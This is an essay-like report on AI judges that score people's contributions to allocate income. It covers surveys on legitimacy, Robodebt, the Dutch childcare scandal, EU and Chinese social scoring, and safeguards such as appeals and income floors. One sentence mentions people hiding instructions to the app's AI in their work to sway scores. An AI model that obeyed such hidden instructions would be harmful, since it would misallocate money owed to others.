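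Early users of SourceCred reported little gaming, although friends could have liked each other's posts to raise their scores. Their communities were small, members often knew one another, and administrators could change the weights if something looked wrong. These conditions are closer to those of a kibbutz than those of a country. Use of SourceCred faded in the early 2020s, apparently because funding ran short and its main developers moved on, so it was never tested on the harder task of paying strangers enough to live on.

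A newer app, AI Internet-Meritocracy, comes much closer to the proposal for a general AI judge. Its developer describes it in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. The app asks an AI what share of the world's economic output a person is worth and divides donations accordingly. The AI searches the web and the person's linked accounts, so people do not have to apply for each project. The developer chose to count only free software, research, and publicity for neglected science, so someone who nurses a parent would score nothing for it. Users can vote to ban anyone who plagiarises or hides instructions to the AI in their work. The app is still a trial version, and its developer suggests testing it with about $1,000.

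### Counting papers when AI can write them

University researchers' livelihoods depend partly on an indicator, because hiring committees look at how many papers candidates have published and where. AI has made this indicator less reliable in theoretical computer science. The programme committee of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, contained 1,665 in November 2026.

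This happened even though the committee had limited each author to five submissions. It also made submissions public under their authors' names, so that a weak paper could embarrass its author, and required a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

The extra papers are not necessarily bad, since AI systems have recently proved some important theorems. A correct proof is useful to other mathematicians whoever found it. But a hiring committee wants to know what the candidate can do, and a paper is weaker evidence of that if an AI did most of the thinking. Checking the proof more carefully would not help the committee divide the credit between the candidate and the AI.

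In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. A candidate would gain nothing from a fourth recent paper unless it was better than one of the other three. Committees would have to spend more time with each candidate than they do when they count papers.

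## Surveys, law and public administration: who accepts being scored

Candidates rejected by a hiring committee may think it misjudged their papers but still accept the university's right to let it decide. If a language model ranked the candidates instead, some might object even after getting the job. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that making an AI system more accurate or aligning its goals with what people want does not answer such objections, because they concern its legitimacy.

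Abiri's main example is social media. The platforms let far more people publish, yet the public still asked why a handful of companies should decide what everyone sees. Some companies added appeals and court-like review boards. Abiri thinks these can make individual decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify the company being in charge. Abiri therefore recommends that institutions people already recognise, such as legislatures, write the important rules and explain them in familiar, plain language. Anyone affected should also be able to get an impartial review and a remedy.

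The opposing view is that people accept what works. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called this "output legitimacy", which a government earns by solving problems rather than by letting people take part. Bansak and Paulson's *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (2024) provides some evidence for this view. Respondents generally preferred human decision-makers, but mainly because many believed that humans perform better. An AI judge with a good record might win these people over.

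However, people's acceptance of a system does not show that it deserves to be accepted. Abiri cites a study in which Chinese respondents considered policies, including online censorship, more legitimate if they had the form of law, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights.

### What people say they would accept

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority. Between 45 and 54 per cent thought AI should play no part in these decisions, and about a third would let it assist with hiring. The respondents came from online panels, not a random sample, though the researchers weighted the answers to match the population.

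Greater familiarity with AI has not obviously made people more willing to accept it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compared two Swiss surveys of about 1,500 people each, from early 2022 and the summer of 2023, before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 per cent, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18 to 26 per cent. Other things besides ChatGPT changed in those 17 months, but Gallup also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026, after improving for two years.

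General questions like these do not show what would change people's minds. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which in each pair they would rather face. The researchers varied the systems' features at random to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a system.

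| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
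| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

People valued a human decision about as much as a two-thirds cut in wrongful rejections, which gives some support to both views of legitimacy. Wang and colleagues also tested why people want an appeal. If people wanted it only to correct mistakes, they should value it more in a system that wrongly rejects 30 per cent of good applicants than in one that rejects 10 per cent. They valued it almost equally in both, which suggests that they partly want an appeal for its own sake. But they may also have doubted that appeals would work well in a system that made so many mistakes. The choices were also hypothetical, and appealing cost nothing.

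On average, the same job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. High participation is therefore weak evidence of acceptance. People who depended on an AI judge for their income would probably submit to it even if they thought it had no right to score them.

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, asked people in the United States and Britain whether they would prefer a public servant or a faster but less accurate AI to decide on welfare benefits. On average, Americans would accept 2.4 percentage points more false rejections to get a decision one week faster, and Britons would accept 5 points more. Claimants were about 6 points less willing than non-claimants to use the AI, on a 100-point scale. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness,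 even when the researchers paid British participants for accurate guesses. A majority could therefore vote for an AI judge while overestimating how willing the people who would depend on it most are to use it.

Dong and colleagues also told some of their British participants that claimants could appeal against a rejection. This had no significant effect on their answers, whereas the right to a human review made a clear difference to Wang and colleagues' job seekers. The job seekers compared two systems side by side and could see when one lacked an appeal, while the British participants read about only one arrangement and may not have given appeals much thought.

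### Biased humans and impartial machines

People are more open to an algorithm when they distrust the human alternative. In Claudy, Aquino and Graso's *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed* (2022), 77 per cent of 118 participants preferred a human manager to an AI for a hiring decision about themselves, although they rated the AI as more impartial on average. One explained, "The machine doesn't take into account my charm". In a second study, with 369 people, 63 per cent chose a human biased in their favour over the AI, but only 19 per cent chose a human biased against them. When they could not tell which way the bias went, 63 per cent chose the AI.

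*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) reports an experiment closer to having an AI judge. Participants earned money from tasks that depended on luck, effort or talent. Each then chose either an algorithm or an uninvolved person to redistribute the earnings between the participant and a partner. The algorithm was based on decisions people had made in an earlier study. More than 60 per cent chose the algorithm, even when the human had no information that could bias them. Those who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were less likely to choose it.

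Participants were nevertheless slightly more satisfied with the humans' decisions. They tolerated divisions that differed from their own ideal if they could see a principle behind them, but reacted very badly to ones with no consistent principle. The stakes were only a few euros, so people might choose differently if their rent depended on the result.

People who trust an AI judge to be impartial might also be slower to complain when it undervalues them, which could let a bad judge go unchallenged. *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, from the University of Exeter, reports that the comparison with AI makes people more aware of human bias. *For Me or Against Me?* found that people react less negatively to an unfavourable decision from an AI than from a human, because they consider the AI fairer.

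### Robodebt

Between 2016 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. If the two sets of records did not match and the person supplied no better evidence, the system divided the year's earnings by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

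Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$500 for every fortnight. The yearly total is right, but she seems to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. She would have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from an employer that had closed years before. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 cases a year, while the new system sent up to 20,000 letters a week.

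The government took years to correct the scheme, although its lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging had no proper legal basis. From March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, though an appeal might have led to a binding ruling, and it continued to average other people's earnings. It conceded only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case, and announced refunds in 2020. The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission, a public inquiry with wide powers, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023.

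Better data would have prevented the student's false debt. The formula crudely averaged earnings, which would be unnecessary now that Australian employers report them every payday. But officials chose to use the formula despite the legal advice, and to make recipients disprove the result. The 2015 budget had already included the expected savings.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, and parents cover the rest of the cost themselves. For years the authority demanded the whole benefit back from parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and a mother could prove that she had paid only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. She would have had to repay the full €10,000, but if the authority had reduced the benefit in proportion to the proven costs, she would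 have owed about €417.

From 2013 a self-learning model used families' characteristics to estimate how likely their claims were to be wrong, and officials checked the applications with the highest risk scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that not having Dutch nationality raised the score, and that officials received no explanation for a family's high score. Parents then had to produce years of invoices and bank statements, often without learning which document was missing.

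The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry reported an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. By 2025 officials had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for full compensation.

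The model made the injustice worse by directing checks at foreigners, but the injustice did not depend on it. In 2014 human investigators suspected a childcare agency in Eindhoven of fraud, and the authority stopped payments to hundreds of families who used it. The all-or-nothing rule ruined families whether a person or a program had selected them. With an unbiased model, the authority would have spread the same excessive debts more evenly.

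### The European ban on social scoring

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of social scoring by companies and public bodies. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to at least one of the following:

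1. Worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data originated.
2. Worse treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour or its gravity.

An allowance based on AI-judged contribution would almost certainly involve evaluating people over time by their social behaviour. Calling the payment a reward would probably not avoid the ban, because under the European Commission's guidelines, treating someone less favourably than others can count even without any particular harm. The legality of the allowance would therefore depend on where the data came from and how much people lost by scoring low.

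Suppose the man who nurses his mother keeps a care diary to claim a carer's bonus, and an AI scores the diary. The data and the bonus belong to the same context, so a modest difference in payment would probably be legal. If the AI also reduced his bonus because of his social media posts, it would be using data from an unrelated context. If a low score left him unable to buy food, a court might well consider this disproportionate, even if the AI had read only the diary. An AI that judged a person's whole contribution would need evidence from every part of life, which would make it much harder to defend.

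The EU's data protection law also gives people a qualified right to avoid decisions made solely by automated means, and to ask for human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. So officials could not avoid the law just by signing whatever an AI judge proposed.

A score that nobody designed may be harder to ban. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes a scenario in which "implicit social scoring" emerges from interactions among AI agents in social welfare.

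### Social credit in China

China's social credit system is a collection of records, blacklists and rewards. It does not give every citizen a single national score, though many people believe it does. Much of the system concerns whether companies obey regulations. The central bank keeps separate records of borrowing. The best-known penalties for individuals come from a court list of people who have not complied with judgments, usually by failing to pay a debt they could afford. People on the list cannot buy plane tickets or most high-speed rail tickets, or send their children to expensive private schools. The list had more than 8 million names in late 2023.

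Some cities have tried giving residents points. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started adults with 1,000 points and added more for volunteering or donations. High scores brought small benefits, such as a discount on heating. In 2019 the national planning agency said that cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. The central government has since published lists of the data and penalties that authorities may use. A March 2025 policy document set out 23 measures to develop the system, but did not include a national personal score.

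When Genia Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin, surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018, 80 per cent approved of social credit systems and 1 per cent disapproved. Some respondents may have been afraid to criticise the government, and only 7 per cent knew that they were part of a local government scheme. In a later experiment, Kostka and two colleagues told Chinese students that the system could be used for repression, and the students' support fell. Some of the approval evidently depended on not knowing how the government could use the system.

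### Who sets the weights

An earlier pilot in Suining, a county in eastern China, shows how easily a score for good behaviour can become a score for obedience. From 2010, residents lost points for drunk driving and also for besieging government offices with complaints. Even state media criticised the scheme. Some Chinese production teams had likewise let members' political attitudes affect their work points.

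Even a small weight on political loyalty can put a loyal worker ahead of a more useful critic. Suppose a nurse's score is 90 per cent usefulness to patients and 10 per cent "civic responsibility". A nurse who scores 80 for usefulness but gets 0 for civic responsibility because she criticises the government ends up with 72. A loyal colleague who scores 70 for usefulness and 100 for civic responsibility gets 73. People could see the 10 per cent if the government published the formula, but instructing a language model to value work that "strengthens public trust" could have the same effect without any visible weight.

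Governments have used lists of opponents in this way. More than 3 million Venezuelans signed petitions for a vote to remove President Hugo Chávez, and their names ended up in a widely available database. In 2011, the economist Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues found that after the list came out, signers' earnings fell about 5 per cent and their employment rate fell 1.3 percentage points, relative to other voters.

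Honest scoring can also be politically useful. Uruguay gave cash to households on the poorer side of a cut-off in an income formula. Marco Manacorda and colleagues found that those who just qualified were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favour the government than those who just missed out. A government that controlled an AI judge would have a similar reason to give more weight to the kinds of work undecided voters do.

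People may also judge an AI system partly by who is in power. Between late 2024 and August 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats who trusted AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent, according to Rutgers, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 per cent. An AI judge could therefore lose trust among one party's supporters after an election even if it remained just as accurate.

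Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose checks and balances among people, the state, companies and powerful AI systems. For an AI judge, parliament could set the weights, an independent agency could run the model and courts could hear complaints. That would make it harder to reward loyalty secretly, but a party that controlled all three could still do it.

### Appeals, several judges and an income floor

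Independent appeals often change the result. Britain's Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, depends on points for difficulties with everyday activities. In recent years claimants have won about two thirds of the cases that tribunals heard. Many people never appeal, and those with strong cases are more likely to persist, so this does not mean that two thirds of all decisions were wrong.

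But Robodebt continued for more than two years after Carney's first ruling, because winning an appeal did not stop the government from averaging anyone else's earnings. Dutch parents could go to court, but for years the judges applied the same harsh rule as the tax authority. Abiri recommends short deadlines, reviewers with full access to the evidence, and a public register of appeals and the rule changes that follow. An appeal body would also need the power to suspend a faulty rule for everyone.

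Using several AI judges would help only partly, since their errors overlap. Suppose each judge's score has a typical error of 10 points. If five judges' errors are independent, their average has a typical error of about 4.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 7.7, and even a thousand judges would not bring it below 7. Taking the middle score would protect people from one corrupt judge, but not from a ministry that gave all five the same instructions.

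A third safeguard is an income floor that no score can reduce. Suppose a typical person scores 50, and the government could pay either 30 euros per point or a floor of 1,000 euros plus 10 euros per point. Both give the typical person 1,500 euros a month. If the judge wrongly lowers the score to 30, the person gets 900 euros without the floor and 1,300 with it. With the floor, each point is worth a third as much, so people have less reason to game the score and less reason to contribute.

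Nobody has tested such a floor alongside a contribution score, but experiments with unconditional payments suggest that most people would keep working. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. They worked about six days a year more than a comparison group, though a change in the benefit rules makes the difference hard to interpret. They also reported more trust in institutions. In an American experiment, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and worked about 1.3 hours a week less than people who received $50 a month.

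The floor would also limit what a government could take from its critics, provided the government could not cut the floor itself. Germany has a constitutional right to a minimum income, but in 2019 its Federal Constitutional Court ruled that job centres could still cut an unemployed person's basic benefit by 30 per cent for breaking the rules, though not by 60 or 100 per cent. The court left room for stopping the benefit completely if someone refused a suitable job without good reason.
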